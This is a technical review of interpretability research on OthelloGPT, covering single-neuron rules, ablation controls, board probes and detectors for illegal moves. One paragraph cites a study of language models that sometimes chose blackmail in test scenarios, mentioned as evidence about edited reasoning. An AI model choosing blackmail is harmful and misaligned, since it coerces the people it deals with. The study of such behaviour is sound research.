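| Filled, no capture: neuron on | B4 empty: neuron off | Gap in move index |
|---|---|---|
| Game 23, index 25 | Game 33, index 25 | 0 |
| Game 4, index 35 | Game 41, index 36 | 1 |
| Game 47, index 40 | Game 15, index 41 | 1 |
| Game 12, index 50 | Game 3, index 50 | 0 |

All four pairs favour the filled-squares rule over a rule that needs only a move to A4. A two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.125, so the matched evidence is at most suggestive. The pairs also provide no evidence about C4 or captures, because B4 is the empty square in each pair and none of the eight moves captured down the column.

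### What a matched test would add

A matched test would use only positions just after a move to A4 and would measure the size of the activation. Some matches are impossible in this column because D4 and E4 are centre squares, which are never empty. An uncaptured white run from B4 must be either one disc long, with C4 empty, or at least four discs long. Captures of two or three discs therefore have no invalid line of the same length.

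Runs of four avoid the problem. White holds B4, C4, D4 and E4 on both boards, but F4 is black on one and empty on the other, so Black captures the run only on the first. The table adds two more pairs to test the conditions on B4 and C4 separately.

| Pair (first board minus second) | Expected difference for a capture neuron | Expected difference for a filled-squares neuron |
|---|---|---|
| White on B4 to E4; F4 black or empty | positive | 0 |
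| Black on B4; C4 white or empty | 0 | positive |
| Black on C4; B4 black or empty | 0 | positive |

If the neuron responds to filled squares but more strongly to captures, all three differences will be positive. The researcher would match each pair on move index, the player to move and the number of discs around the column, then report the median difference and the share of pairs above a threshold.

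Each game contains at most one move to A4, so every observation would come from a different game and ordinary paired tests would apply. Only two of the 50 games had a useful board, one with an uncaptured run through B4 and C4, so collecting 100 such boards would take roughly 2,500 games, and more if the run has to be exactly four discs long. A program can easily generate that many random games.

Even a clear result for L1N421 would describe only one neuron in one column, since the rule does not carry over to other squares.

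### Other work on how the model computes colour

Lin and colleagues used L1N421 to illustrate their "bag of heuristics" conjecture, that OthelloGPT works out the board by adding up many local rules, each usually but not always right, rather than by a single short algorithm. In support, they observed that the probe's reading of a square often moves back and forth through layers 0 to 4, as it would if later rules corrected earlier ones. They could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside the rules.

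A rule based on filled squares can be useful even though it makes mistakes. In the 50 games, assuming after every move to A4 that B4 and C4 are both "theirs" would be right 37 times (74%). Assuming this only when both squares are filled would be right in 37 of 44 games (84%). The rule is also easy to compute in an early layer, because it depends only on which squares have appeared in the list. Identifying captures exactly requires the current colours, which depend on all the earlier captures.

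*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how well this kind of information predicts the state of the whole board. Linear probes given only the disc placements, without captures, scored about 0.81 at labelling squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", where 1 is perfect. Probes on OthelloGPT's residual stream at layer 6 scored 0.986. The model must therefore do much more than track where players put their discs, and rules like the one for L1N421 can only be a first approximation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the board representation is complete by the middle layers, which leaves several layers after L1N421 for corrections.

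Disc colour may play a larger part in another early-layer mechanism. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied a smaller Othello model with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. They traced a unit that represented a newly captured disc back to three units in layer 0, one for each disc on the line. In their account, the attention heads supply the colours, and the layer-1 MLP responds only when all three signals are present. The example came from one input, in which the players placed the three discs on successive moves, so the colours alternated automatically. A position with the same squares filled but no capture would test whether the colours matter.

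In a 2025 study, Maar gave the attention heads a larger role. Most heads attend mainly to one player's moves, and Maar proposed that they copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving extra weight to moves that turned the disc over. Maar tested a simplified version on 64,000 games by keeping only the parts of the residual stream that represent colours and captures, along with the average vector. The probe's reading after the attention heads then matched the original reading on about 82% of filled squares. This suggests that copying colours explains much, but not all, of what the heads do.

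Maar also tested whether neurons for specific captures determine which discs the model treats as newly turned. For each move, Maar set all neurons except those that matched the captures taking place to their average activation. In the early layers, this worked no better than setting every neuron to its average. Maar took the result as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but warned that the code might contain an error.

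L1N421 suggests another possible explanation. Maar selected neurons by comparing each capture with all other cases. For the capture of B4 and C4 from A4, nobody has just moved to A4 in nearly all of those other cases, and L1N421 is off in them. It would therefore probably pass as a capture neuron, even though it also activates without a capture. If many of the selected neurons were like this, keeping them while removing the neurons that correct them would leave errors in the board.

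A neuron's output can also differ from what its activation suggests. Singh and colleagues examined the four neurons whose activity best predicted that the last move had flipped the disc on G2. Two of them wrote "G2 is theirs" to the residual stream, while the other two had different functions related to G2. Studies of disc colour therefore need to check both what activates a neuron and what it writes.

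In March 2025, alfredclwong still considered how OthelloGPT computes colours an open question, and noted that most known mechanisms came from the end of the model's computation. Later papers differ in how they describe Lin and colleagues' finding. Singh and colleagues repeat the rule with B4 and C4 "occupied". Cao and colleagues cite the same report for a layer-1 neuron that fires after a flanking move (one that captures discs) and updates the board to flip those discs. If that neuron is L1N421, the seven games in which it activated without a capture down the column contradict their description.

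## Ablating rule neurons against a matched control pattern

The rule for L1N421 came from tracing one neuron through 50 games. In 2025, Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules by fitting decision trees to the activations of OthelloGPT's neurons. They then ablated the neurons whose rules matched a chosen board pattern to test whether the model uses those neurons to predict legal moves. Their control was a different pattern that makes the same move legal.

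### From a decision tree to a rule

To build a decision tree for a neuron, a program finds the yes-or-no question that splits a sample of boards into the two groups with the most uniform activations. It then repeats the search within each group. Each path through the finished tree ends in a group of boards, and the tree's prediction for those boards is their mean activation.

The next table shows an invented tree for a neuron like L5N415, fitted to 1,000 boards.

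| Path through the tree | Boards | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| F4 is not "mine" | 650 | 0.01 |
| F4 is "mine", F3 is not "theirs" | 200 | 0.00 |
| F4 is "mine", F3 is "theirs", F2 is filled | 100 | 0.00 |
| F4 is "mine", F3 is "theirs", F2 is empty | 50 | 1.90 |

Only the last path has a high mean, so the rule is "F2 is empty and F3 is theirs and F4 is mine".

To score the rule, the researcher chooses a threshold above which the neuron counts as on. Suppose that it is on for 54 boards, and that the rule holds for 48 of those. Precision is 48/50 = 0.96, because the rule holds for 50 boards in all, and recall is 48/54 = 0.89. F1 combines the two:

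F1 = 2 × 48 / (50 + 54) = 0.92

Singh and colleagues also report R², the share of the variation in activation that the tree predicts. It exceeded 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, or about 45%. They tried training sets of 60 to 30,000 games and found little improvement beyond 6,000.

The program fits the tree to unmatched boards, so confounds can affect the rule. If two facts nearly always occur together in the games, the rule may include the wrong one, and the few boards that separate them will hardly change the score. The two rival rules for L1N421, for example, differed on only seven of 50 games. A neuron's input weights offer a check that does not depend on which boards are common. Singh and colleagues compared these weights with the probe directions for "mine", "theirs", "empty", "flipped" and "just played" on each square, and picked out the directions with unusually high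 or low similarity.

### Two patterns for the same move

For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns of three squares. One runs diagonally towards the middle of the board and the other along a row or column. Three squares are just enough for a valid line of length 1. The diagram shows two such patterns for F2, with T for "theirs" and M for "mine". Dots mark squares outside the pattern, which may be in any state.

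```
     Diagonal pattern        Straight pattern

     1 2 3 4 5               1 2 3 4 5
D    . . . M .          D    . . . . .
E    . . T . .          E    . . . . .
F    . ? . . .          F    . ? T M .
```

They randomly assigned one pattern as the test and the other as the control. They ablated the neurons whose rules corresponded to the test pattern and measured how far the model's output for the candidate square fell on boards with that pattern. For comparison, they measured the fall on boards where the control pattern makes the same move legal. If the neurons matter only for the test pattern, this second fall should be close to zero.

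The two measures are the logit, which is the raw score the model gives a move before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the probability itself. The table gives the average drop in each. The rows for the 12 squares around the centre are calculated from the other rows, assuming every square has equal weight.

| Measure and squares | Test pattern | Control pattern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
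| Logit, all 60 squares | 1.612 | 0.723 | 2.2 |
| Logit, 48 squares outside the centre | 1.854 | 0.682 | 2.7 |
| Logit, 12 squares around the centre | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.7 |
| Probability, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 | 1.8 |
| Probability, 48 squares outside the centre | 0.062 | 0.031 | 2.0 |
| Probability, 12 squares around the centre | 0.037 | 0.031 | 1.2 |

If the other moves' logits stay the same, a drop of 1.612 cuts the odds of the move to about a fifth of their former value, and a drop of 0.723 cuts them to about half. The ratio between the test and control drops is smaller in probability than in logits because a probability cannot fall below zero. A move that starts at 0.10 would fall by 0.078 in the test condition and by 0.049 in the control, a ratio of 1.6.

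The paper's abstract reports a much larger contrast for a specific square, with about five to ten times more damage to the model's ability to predict legal moves for the test patterns. Part of the gap between that figure and the averages may come from how the paper scores predictions. Singh and colleagues count a prediction as accurate if the move stays among the top *n*, where *n* is the number of legal moves on that board. In one of their examples, ablation lowered the logit of D1 from 8.56 to 4.05, which cuts its odds about 90-fold, but the prediction still counted as accurate because the illegal moves were at about 2.2. On another board, D1 ended at 1.61, below some illegal moves, and the prediction counted as wrong.

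A threshold like this can turn a modest difference into a large one. Suppose that legal moves start between 2 and 10 points above the best illegal move, spread evenly over that range. A drop of 2.5 points then makes 6% of the predictions wrong, while doubling the drop to 5 points makes 37.5% wrong, six times as many.

### Why the control drop is so large

On average, the drop in the control condition was 45% of the drop in the test condition. General damage from ablation could be one reason for the control drop, since fixing the values of several neurons might disturb the model whatever those neurons do. Results for single neurons make this less likely. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* identified 610 neurons that predict patterns for a single move with F1 above 0.99 across 60,000 boards. Ablating one of them in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of that move by 1.5% on average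 and changed the probabilities of the other squares by only 0.03%.

Many of the 610 neurons respond to any of several patterns that make the same move legal, which is a better explanation. If a neuron's rule is "the diagonal pattern or the straight pattern", ablating it harms the prediction on both sets of boards. The control is strict because it measures the same move. A control that measured a different square would probably show almost no drop, but it could not distinguish neurons for one pattern from neurons that promote F2 in general.

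The two patterns can also occur on the same board, so ablation will also lower the logit on any control boards that contain the test pattern. This overlap could explain the whole control drop only if about 45% of control boards contained the test pattern and it had its full effect on each of them. Using only control boards without the test pattern would remove the overlap, and the remaining drop would measure how much the two patterns share neurons.

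Both explanations predict weaker results near the centre, where the logit fell further in the control condition than in the test condition. The 12 squares around the centre have room for a capture in all eight directions, while the other 48 have room in only three or five. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these directions has an independent 15% chance of holding a valid line. If one line from a square is valid, the chance that at least one other is valid too is 68% for a square near the centre, 48% for a square with five directions and 28% for a square with three.

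If the board has another valid line, the move is legal even without the test pattern and other neurons still promote it, so the drop on test boards should be smaller. The drop on control boards should be larger, because one of the extra lines may be the test pattern.

The probability figures for the 12 squares are equal to within rounding error, so the evidence that the ablated neurons are specific to one pattern comes from the 48 outer squares. A count of the outer squares where the test drop exceeded the control drop would help, since a few very large drops could raise the average.

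### What equal distance leaves unequal

To avoid confounding the test and control conditions, Singh and colleagues chose the two patterns to have equal Manhattan distance (steps along rows and columns) from the four centre squares. Squares near the centre fill earlier than squares at the edge, so patterns at different distances would tend to appear at different stages of the game.

The match is looser than it sounds. Both patterns include F2, which is three Manhattan steps from the nearest centre square, E4. But the diagonal pattern's two discs are one and zero steps from the centre, while the straight pattern's are two and one. A diagonal move towards the middle usually covers two steps and a straight move covers one, so corresponding discs in the two patterns are rarely the same distance from the centre.

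Both patterns concern the same move, have a line length of 1 and contain the same number of filled squares, but they are not matched for game phase. D4 has a disc from the start, so the diagonal pattern needs only one more square to be filled, while the straight pattern needs both F3 and F4. The diagonal pattern can therefore appear earlier in the game.

The patterns may also occur at different rates, which affects which neurons the researcher ablates. A tree with few questions tends to leave out rare patterns because they contribute little to the total error. The list of neurons for a rare pattern is then likely to be incomplete, and ablating an incomplete list causes a smaller drop.

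Random assignment cancels these differences on average, because the diagonal pattern is the test on about half of the squares. Suppose ablation always lowers the logit by an extra amount *d* on diagonal boards, whichever neurons it affects. Over 60 squares, the bias that random assignment leaves in the average has a standard deviation of *d*/√60, or about 0.13*d*. The observed difference between test and control is 0.889, so *d* would have to be about 3.4 for a bias of two standard deviations to account for it. That is twice the drop in the test condition, so a general difference between diagonal and straight patterns is not a plausible explanation for the overall result.

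Random assignment does not help with a single square. The next table gives invented drops for one square, where diagonal boards always lose an extra 0.4 and the neurons' own pattern always loses an extra 0.9.

| Neurons ablated | Drop on diagonal boards | Drop on straight boards |
|---|---|---|
| For the diagonal pattern | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| For the straight pattern | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The difference is 1.9 − 0.6 = 1.3 if the diagonal pattern is the test, and 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 if the straight pattern is. Running the experiment both ways and averaging gives 0.9, the correct answer. This doubles the number of ablations but makes the result for each square usable. If game phase causes the 0.4, matching the boards on move index as well would reduce it.

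### Detecting a feature and acting on it

A rule's F1 depends only on when the neuron is active. The neuron's effect on the rest of the model also depends on its output weights, so a neuron that detects a pattern perfectly can write almost anything to the residual stream.

For example, Singh and colleagues used two measures to rank neurons that detect a newly flipped disc on G2. One was the F1 of each neuron's decision tree, and the other was the neuron's contribution to the probe direction for "G2 is theirs", calculated from its activation and output weights. Only two of the four neurons with the highest F1 wrote "G2 is theirs", so using F1 alone to find the neurons that update G2 would have wrongly included the other two.

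This reading assumes that the model stores the board only in the probe directions. If the residual stream held a second copy elsewhere, the other two neurons might be writing to that. Singh and colleagues tested for a second copy at the end of layer 5, where a probe was 99.4% accurate on 10,000 test games. They removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe, which scored 33%, no better than guessing among three states. This rules out another copy that a linear probe could read at that layer.

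A neuron can suppress the move whose pattern it detects. When *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* ablated pattern neurons in layer 7, the probability of the legal move rose by 15% on average, so these neurons normally lower it. The report tentatively attributes this to the need to spread probability evenly over the legal moves, so the last layer may be lowering the probability of moves that earlier layers promoted too strongly. Averaging over all detectors could hide both promotion and suppression. For example, if ablating each of nine neurons changed the probability by −1.5% and ablating a tenth changed it by +15%, the mean change would be only +0.15%.

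The type of intervention also matters. Singh and colleagues removed rule neurons, which tests whether the model needs them. For captures, *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model* instead kept the rule neurons and averaged out the others, which tests whether the rule neurons are enough on their own. Its negative result is compatible with a large drop from ablation, because a neuron can be necessary for a prediction that also requires many others.

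### Rules for learned units on a 6×6 board

In a UCLA master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) applied decision trees to learned units instead of neurons. The model has six layers, plays on a 6×6 board and predicts legal moves with 99.62% accuracy. Zhang trained sparse autoencoders on its residual stream, as well as transcoders, which are networks that replace an MLP with a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. Each autoencoder and transcoder had 8,192 units.

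In the transcoder for layer 0, trees predicted 58.1% of the analysed units with F1 above 0.99, compared with 1.8% in layer 5. The 320 facts that Singh and colleagues used describe only individual squares and the last move, so their trees could represent a clock neuron only through squares that tend to fill late. Zhang's trees could represent one directly because they could use about 700 facts, including the stage of the game, the number of discs and the number of legal moves. For example, the rule for unit N1700 in layer 1 is "at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves", with an F1 of 0.959. In the game that Zhang examined, the unit's activation rose from 0.9 at step 27 to 11.0 at step 32.

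These F1 scores need careful interpretation because Zhang sampled active and inactive positions in balanced numbers. Suppose that a rule holds for 96% of a unit's active positions and 4% of its inactive ones. On a balanced sample, its F1 is 0.96. If the unit is active in only 1% of ordinary positions, then among 10,000 positions the rule holds for 96 active positions and 396 inactive ones, and F1 falls to 0.32.

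The thesis also compares two scores that are not comparable. It argues that Singh and colleagues reached an R² of only about 0.8 because single neurons mix several features, while sparse units reach an F1 above 0.99. Suppose a rule holds on 10% of boards, and a neuron outputs 1 on half of those boards, 3 on the other half and 0 on all other boards. The rule perfectly predicts whether the neuron is on, so F1 is 1, but R² is only 0.78 because the rule does not predict the size of the activation. The 610 neurons described above also have F1 above 0.99, although they are ordinary MLP neurons.

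Zhang then changed the activations of particular units at chosen positions in one 32-move game and recorded the probability the model assigned to moves that would be legal only if the board or the last move were different. This is a more specific test than measuring a drop in the correct move's probability, because general damage to the model is unlikely to raise the probability of exactly those moves. Squares are numbered from 0 to 35.

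| Change to the units | Probability before | After | After ablating an unrelated unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0: "the last move was 32" swapped for "the last move was 18" | 0.05% | 14.1% | |
| Layer 4: nine transcoder units for an opposing disc on square 8 set to zero | 0.02% | 7.37% | 0.02% |
| Layer 4: ten autoencoder units for an opposing disc on square 20 set to zero | 19.98% | 34.06% | 20.37% |

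Zeroing units about square 8 in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. Zhang suggests that later layers may recover the information or that other units duplicate it. In another test, Zhang ablated a layer-1 unit whose rule had an F1 of 0.991. The total probability of legal moves rose from 75.1% to 91.4%, so at that position the unit was making the prediction worse.

Zhang's controls are weaker than those of Singh and colleagues. For square 8, Zhang compared nine related units with a single unrelated one. Only about 30 of the 8,192 units in that transcoder are active at a typical position, and setting an inactive unit to zero changes nothing, so a control unit has to be active. Zhang's control unit apparently was active, because ablating it moved the probability of two other moves from 25.68% to 26.01%. A matched control would be to ablate nine active units that represent an opposing disc on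 a different square and have a similar total activation.

A single game is also a poor guide to the typical size of the effect. When Zhang repeated the autoencoder test on other squares, the probability rose from 1.06% to 21.76% for square 14 but only from 1.49% to 4.86% for square 8. Zhang notes that each unit is active in only a small share of games, which makes large-scale tests difficult. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the pattern first and then finding boards that contain it. The same approach would work for learned units.

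## Comparing two moves from the same position

A researcher can get a closer match by comparing two moves from the same position than by comparing two separate games. Both branches have the same history, earlier board and move index, so none of these can cause a difference between them. *From States to Dynamics*, by Cao and colleagues, is built around such pairs. It studies the residual stream after layer 5, but the same pairs would work for a single neuron.

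One comparison is between a legal move that flips a particular disc and a legal move that doesn't. The other is between illegal and legal moves.

### Flipping one disc or leaving it alone

The diagram shows the middle of the board after Black opens at C4. White has three legal moves, marked a, b and c, and each flips exactly one black disc.

```
    2 3 4 5 6
B   . . . . .
C   . a X b .
D   . . X X .
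E   . c X O .
F   . . . . .
```

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model represents that a move to C3 turns D4 white. Comparing D4 before and after the move would be misleading, because the model labels discs relative to whose turn it is.

| | Colour of D4 | Player to move | Label of D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before White's move | black | White | theirs |
| After C3, which flips D4 | white | Black | theirs |
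| After C5, which flips D5 | black | Black | mine |

The disc that flips keeps its label, while the disc that stays black gets a new one. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the move from that of the change of turn.

Cao and colleagues collected moves that flip exactly one disc and paired each with a control, another legal move from the same position that does not flip that disc. They excluded positions where either player had to pass around the time of the move, because the same player would then move twice in a row and the expected labels would be reversed.

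The main result uses only "strict" controls, in which the new disc and every disc it flips are off all eight lines through the disc under study. C5 is not a strict control for C3 because it lies on a diagonal through D4 and flips D5, which is in D4's row. A local rule like the one for L1N421 could change the model's representation of D4 in response to either disc. E3 (c) fails for similar reasons, so this position has no strict control. In a later position from the study, White's move to D7 flips C6, and a move to G1 is the strict control.

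About a fifth of the moves collected have no strict control, and these may not be a random sample. Strict controls are probably harder to find for discs near the centre, because a disc on D4 has 27 other squares on its lines and a disc on B2 has 23.

### The quota and the 13.98 logits

Cao and colleagues selected 40 moves with a strict control at each of the 25 move indices from 10 to 34, or 1,000 in all. They say they did this because move index is the strongest nuisance variable in this comparison and because their other experiments cover the same range.

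The pairing already gives both branches the same move index, so the quota only controls how much each stage of the game counts in the average.

To read the board, they used a probe designed by Lee and colleagues. It learns one vector *r* for each square and one vector *f* for each label, along with a map *M* that turns the residual-stream vector *h* into a matrix:

score for a square and label = *r* · *M*(*h*) · *f*

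In Lee and colleagues' probe, each label's vector needs only two numbers, one for the direction that separates empty squares from filled ones and one for the direction that separates "mine" from "theirs". As with the earlier linear probes, editing the residual stream with this probe made the model's predicted moves fit the altered board, with almost no errors. The version of the probe in *From States to Dynamics* labelled 99.2% of squares correctly.

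For each pair, Cao and colleagues subtracted the probe's score for "theirs" from its score for "mine" at the flipped disc's square, then compared the two branches. The average gap between branches was 13.98 logits (95% interval 13.86 to 14.10). These logits are the probe's raw scores, not the model's scores for its next move. If the gap is centred on zero, the probe's odds are about 1,100 to 1 for "theirs" after the flip and for "mine" after the control.

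The interval also shows that the average does not come from a few extreme pairs. For 1,000 pairs, an interval this narrow implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 logits, so the mean is about seven standard deviations above zero. Therefore, at most about 2% of the pairs can have a gap of zero or less, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The size of the gap is less meaningful, because another probe with the same accuracy could have larger or smaller scores, and this one was trained on most of the games that supplied the pairs. Any accurate probe would have to produce a gap here. The result confirms that the model has updated the flipped disc by layer 5, but it does not identify which neurons or attention heads make the update.

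### Why the bootstrap keeps both ends of a change together

Cao and colleagues also drew an arrow for each group of squares, such as the opponent's unflipped discs, from the average score before the move to the average after it. Each arrow shows a change, so its uncertainty depends on how the scores before and after the move vary together. The next table gives invented scores for an unflipped disc in three games.

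| Game | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | −7 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | −8 | 8 | 16 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A disc that the model represents strongly has values far from zero, on opposite sides, before and after its label switches, so the change varies twice as much as either value. An interval based on only one of the values would be half as wide as it should be. In the real data, such intervals would have been too narrow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 on the scale from "theirs" to "mine". If the two values were independent and had equal spread, the factor would be about 1.4.

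They therefore resampled whole events, each made up of one flipping move and its control, and calculated the change within each event. This also prevents the 13 or so unflipped opponent's discs on each board from counting as independent observations. If some games supplied several events, the resampling unit should be the game, and the interval for the 13.98 logits would be wider. Even if it were three times as wide, it would run only from about 13.6 to 14.3.

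### Games that differ in one legal or illegal move

For the comparison with illegal moves, Cao and colleagues divided the possible violations into three rules and six categories. The examples are for White in the position above.

| Rule broken | Square chosen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Play on an empty square | The player's own disc | none |
| | An opponent's disc | C4 |
| Flank an opposing disc | Empty, with no disc next to it | H8 |
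| | Empty, next to the player's own discs only | none |
| | Empty, next to an opposing disc, but with no valid line | B4 |
| Move in turn | Empty, and would capture only for the opponent | F6 |

White's only disc is on a centre square, which is not in the model's vocabulary, so the first category has no example here. The line down from B4 is invalid, so this category is the closest of the six to a comparison of valid and invalid lines.

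Each game was forked at one move into up to nine branches: the move the player made, two other legal moves, and one illegal move from each available category. The branches are identical before and after the fork. The 3,923 games gave 34,546 branches.

On a separate set of games, they trained two linear probes on the residual stream at the fork. The first predicted whether the move was legal and reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out games. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second probe predicted which rule the move broke, or that it was legal. It was correct 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and was least accurate on moves to occupied squares.

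The moves in a set differ in square as well as in class, although Cao and colleagues write that only class varies. A move to a corner at move 12 is nearly always illegal, so a probe could beat chance by combining the last move with the move index, without using the board. Pairs from one position cannot remove this confound, because each square in that position is either legal or illegal for a given player. A useful baseline would predict legality from the square and the move index alone.

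The second legal control in each game allows a check on the method. Scoring one legal control against the other should give 0.5, because both moves are legal. For the probes, the result was 0.4875, with an interval of 0.4587 to 0.5144. If substituting moves had favoured one branch over another, the value could have moved away from 0.5. The check cannot detect a difference that always accompanies illegality, because neither control has it.

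### The step-length detector

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures the distance between the residual-stream vectors after consecutive moves:

*d* = length of (vector after this move − vector after the previous move)

It then compares this step with the steps in legal games at the same move index, which have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

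*g* = −(*d* − *μ*) / *σ*

The minus sign gives unusually short steps a high score. The detector combines these scores over a short window of moves. Computing *μ* and *σ* separately for each move index keeps game phase from raising or lowering the scores.

On 500 games, 20 for each move index from 10 to 34, the AUROC was 0.681. For two normal distributions with equal spread, this corresponds to a shift of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The same measurement on the units of the best of eight sparse autoencoders gave about 0.75, which is probably slightly high because the best was picked using the same games. Step length beat the vector's length and the angle between consecutive steps in eight of the nine spaces tested.

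The detector makes too many errors to judge single moves. At the threshold that Cao and colleagues chose, 37% of the legal controls in the 500 games scored as illegal. Across all scored positions, the detector caught 66% of the illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of the legal ones. In a game with one illegal move among 50, these rates would give about 16 false alarms, and about 4% of alarms would be correct.

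### Do short steps reflect illegality or missing flips?

Every legal move in Othello flips at least one disc. An illegal move flips none, so fewer squares change and the vector may need less updating. The detector might respond to the number of changed squares rather than to the violation. This is an inference from the rules, and the study does not test it. The check that compares two legal moves would not reveal the problem, because both moves flip discs.

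The argument depends on what the model stores. The next table shows the number of changes on a board with 26 discs, assuming that after an illegal move the model passes the turn, adds a disc if the square was empty and otherwise leaves the board unchanged.

| Move | Squares that change on the board | Squares whose "mine", "theirs" or "empty" label changes | Discs just flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, flips three discs | 4 | 24 | 3 |
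| Legal, flips one disc | 2 | 26 | 1 |
| Illegal, empty square | 1 | 27 | 0 |
| Illegal, occupied square | 0 | 26 | 0 |

The prediction reverses if we count label changes, because every unflipped disc changes label when the turn passes. Illegal moves to empty squares should then produce the longest steps. But Nanda and colleagues found that OthelloGPT has separate linear representations of which discs the last move flipped, and these could make the steps after legal moves longer.

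The results for separate rules also count against the simplest version of the argument, that the number of changed squares on the board determines the step length. If it did, moves to occupied squares would be the easiest to detect. Cao and colleagues found the opposite, with an AUROC of 0.60 for those moves and 0.76 for moves that flank nothing. Flips may still explain part of the detector's success.

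The same issue arises in other studies that compare continuations of one position. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, by contrasting the line of play that the program's search rated best with a line it rated lower. In chess, the higher-rated lines might contain more captures, for example, and starting both lines from the same position would not remove that difference.

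Pairs matched on the number of discs flipped would test the explanation. An exact match between a legal and an illegal move is impossible in ordinary Othello, but the researcher has several alternatives:

- Compare legal moves from the same position that flip different numbers of discs. If the average step is 10.0 for one disc, 10.4 for two and 10.8 for three (invented numbers), a straight line predicts 9.6 for none. An average of 9.6 for illegal moves would suggest that flips explain the difference, while 9.0 would leave 0.6 unexplained. The prediction lies outside the range of the legal moves, so it depends on the line staying straight.
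- Use only legal moves that flip one disc as controls, which reduces the mismatch to a single disc.
- Match moves that are out of turn with legal moves that flip as many discs as the out-of-turn move would flip for the opponent. The model's move lists do not mark passes, so the model may treat such a move as legal after a pass and represent the flips.

A different game could separate legality from flipping completely. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines each game in a family by a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a separate rule for how a move changes the board. In a version where a legal move must flank a disc but no move flips anything, legal moves and illegal moves to empty squares would each change one square. The researcher would need to train a new model on that game.

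### Keeping or regenerating the later moves

In the forked games, Cao and colleagues kept the original game's later moves in every branch. Two branches then differ in a single move, so any later difference comes from that move. The disadvantage is that the later moves were originally played on a different board.

This problem affects the legal controls too. Each game in the file has 60 moves and fills every playable square once. If a fork replaces a move to one empty square with a move to another, the new square comes up again later in the list, when it is already occupied, and the original square never gets a disc. So even a branch with a legal substitute contains an illegal move later.

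Moves after the fork can also affect the detector's score at the fork. The branches' scores can begin to differ up to three moves before the fork, so the window must include moves after the one it scores. Some of the 0.681 could come from how poorly those moves fit the altered board. The legality probes avoid this problem because they read the vector at the forked move, where OthelloGPT's attention heads use only that move and earlier ones.

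Cao and colleagues made a second set of branches in which the model generated every move after the fork, four times per branch. They used the same sequence of random numbers in each branch so that chance differences in sampling would partly cancel. The later moves follow from the model's own predictions on the altered game, although some may still be illegal. But the branches differ in many of these moves, so the researcher can no longer attribute a later difference to the forked move alone.

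More than eight moves after the fork, the branches with an illegal move and those with a legal substitute differed by no more than 0.5% in their distance from the original game. By 13 moves, the order of the two distances had reversed. Without the legal branches, the distance after an illegal move could look like a lasting effect of breaking a rule, even though any changed move has a similar effect.

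Work on language models gives another reason to be careful with unnatural inputs. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) edited the written reasoning of models in test scenarios where they sometimes chose blackmail. Sentences written by hand or copied from another context changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences with the same intended meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects. Of the handwritten sentences, 24.5% had no effect on the nearby reasoning, compared with 11.4% of the generated ones.

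An illegal Othello move is like a sentence written by a person, in that the model would rarely produce it. Regenerating the moves that follow does not make the illegal move more natural. Measuring an effect at the moment of the move requires only that the earlier moves stay the same, so the later moves are unnecessary. For later effects, the two sets of branches measure different things, and a study should report both.

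### What the file of games leaves out

Cao and colleagues warn that sampling with a different seed is not a replication in their data, because every sample comes from the start of the sorted file. Hugging Face's *Stream*, the documentation for the shuffling tool, explains that the tool fills a buffer with the first rows, picks from the buffer at random and replaces each chosen row with the next one. The game sets for different experiments also overlap, because each experiment starts from the beginning of the file.

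If the training rows keep the file's alphabetical order, the first 11,000 games all begin with the same three moves, because each three-move opening outside the truncated part has more than 15,000 games.

The truncated part consists of the games that begin with one of the four opening moves. These make up 10.78% of the games instead of 25%, a shortfall too large to be due to chance in so many games. Apart from this, tests of the first few moves found no departure from random legal play.

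Neither fault can create a false difference within a pair, because both branches come from the same game. The faults do limit how far the result generalizes. Many of OthelloGPT's neurons are specific to particular squares, so a result from one opening may not hold for the mirrored squares in another, even though the rules are the same.

### Applying the design to a neuron

For a neuron, the researcher would record the activation after each of the two moves and subtract one from the other. The researcher would not need to choose between original and regenerated later moves, because later moves cannot affect the activation.

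L5N415 appears to detect a valid line from F2 through F3 to F4, so the researcher would choose moves by the previous player that make or break that line. The diagram shows two pairs of such moves from the next player's viewpoint, with T for "theirs" and M for "mine".

```
                                    F2  F3  F4  F5
Flip F4:  control move              ?   T   M   .    valid
          move that flips F4        ?   T   T   .    invalid

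Flip F3:  move that flips F3        ?   T   M   .    valid
          control move              ?   M   M   .    no run
```

Both boards in each pair have the same squares filled. The flipping move has to capture along a column or diagonal so that it changes nothing else in row F. A strict control leaves row F unchanged.

The table gives the expected difference, with the activation on the valid line first, for four simple invented neurons.

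| What the neuron responds to | Pair that flips F4 | Pair that flips F3 |
|---|---|---|
| F4 is "mine" | 1 | 0 |
| F3 is "theirs" | 0 | 1 |
| A disc in row F has just flipped | −1 | 1 |
| F3 is "theirs" and F4 is "mine" | 1 | 1 |

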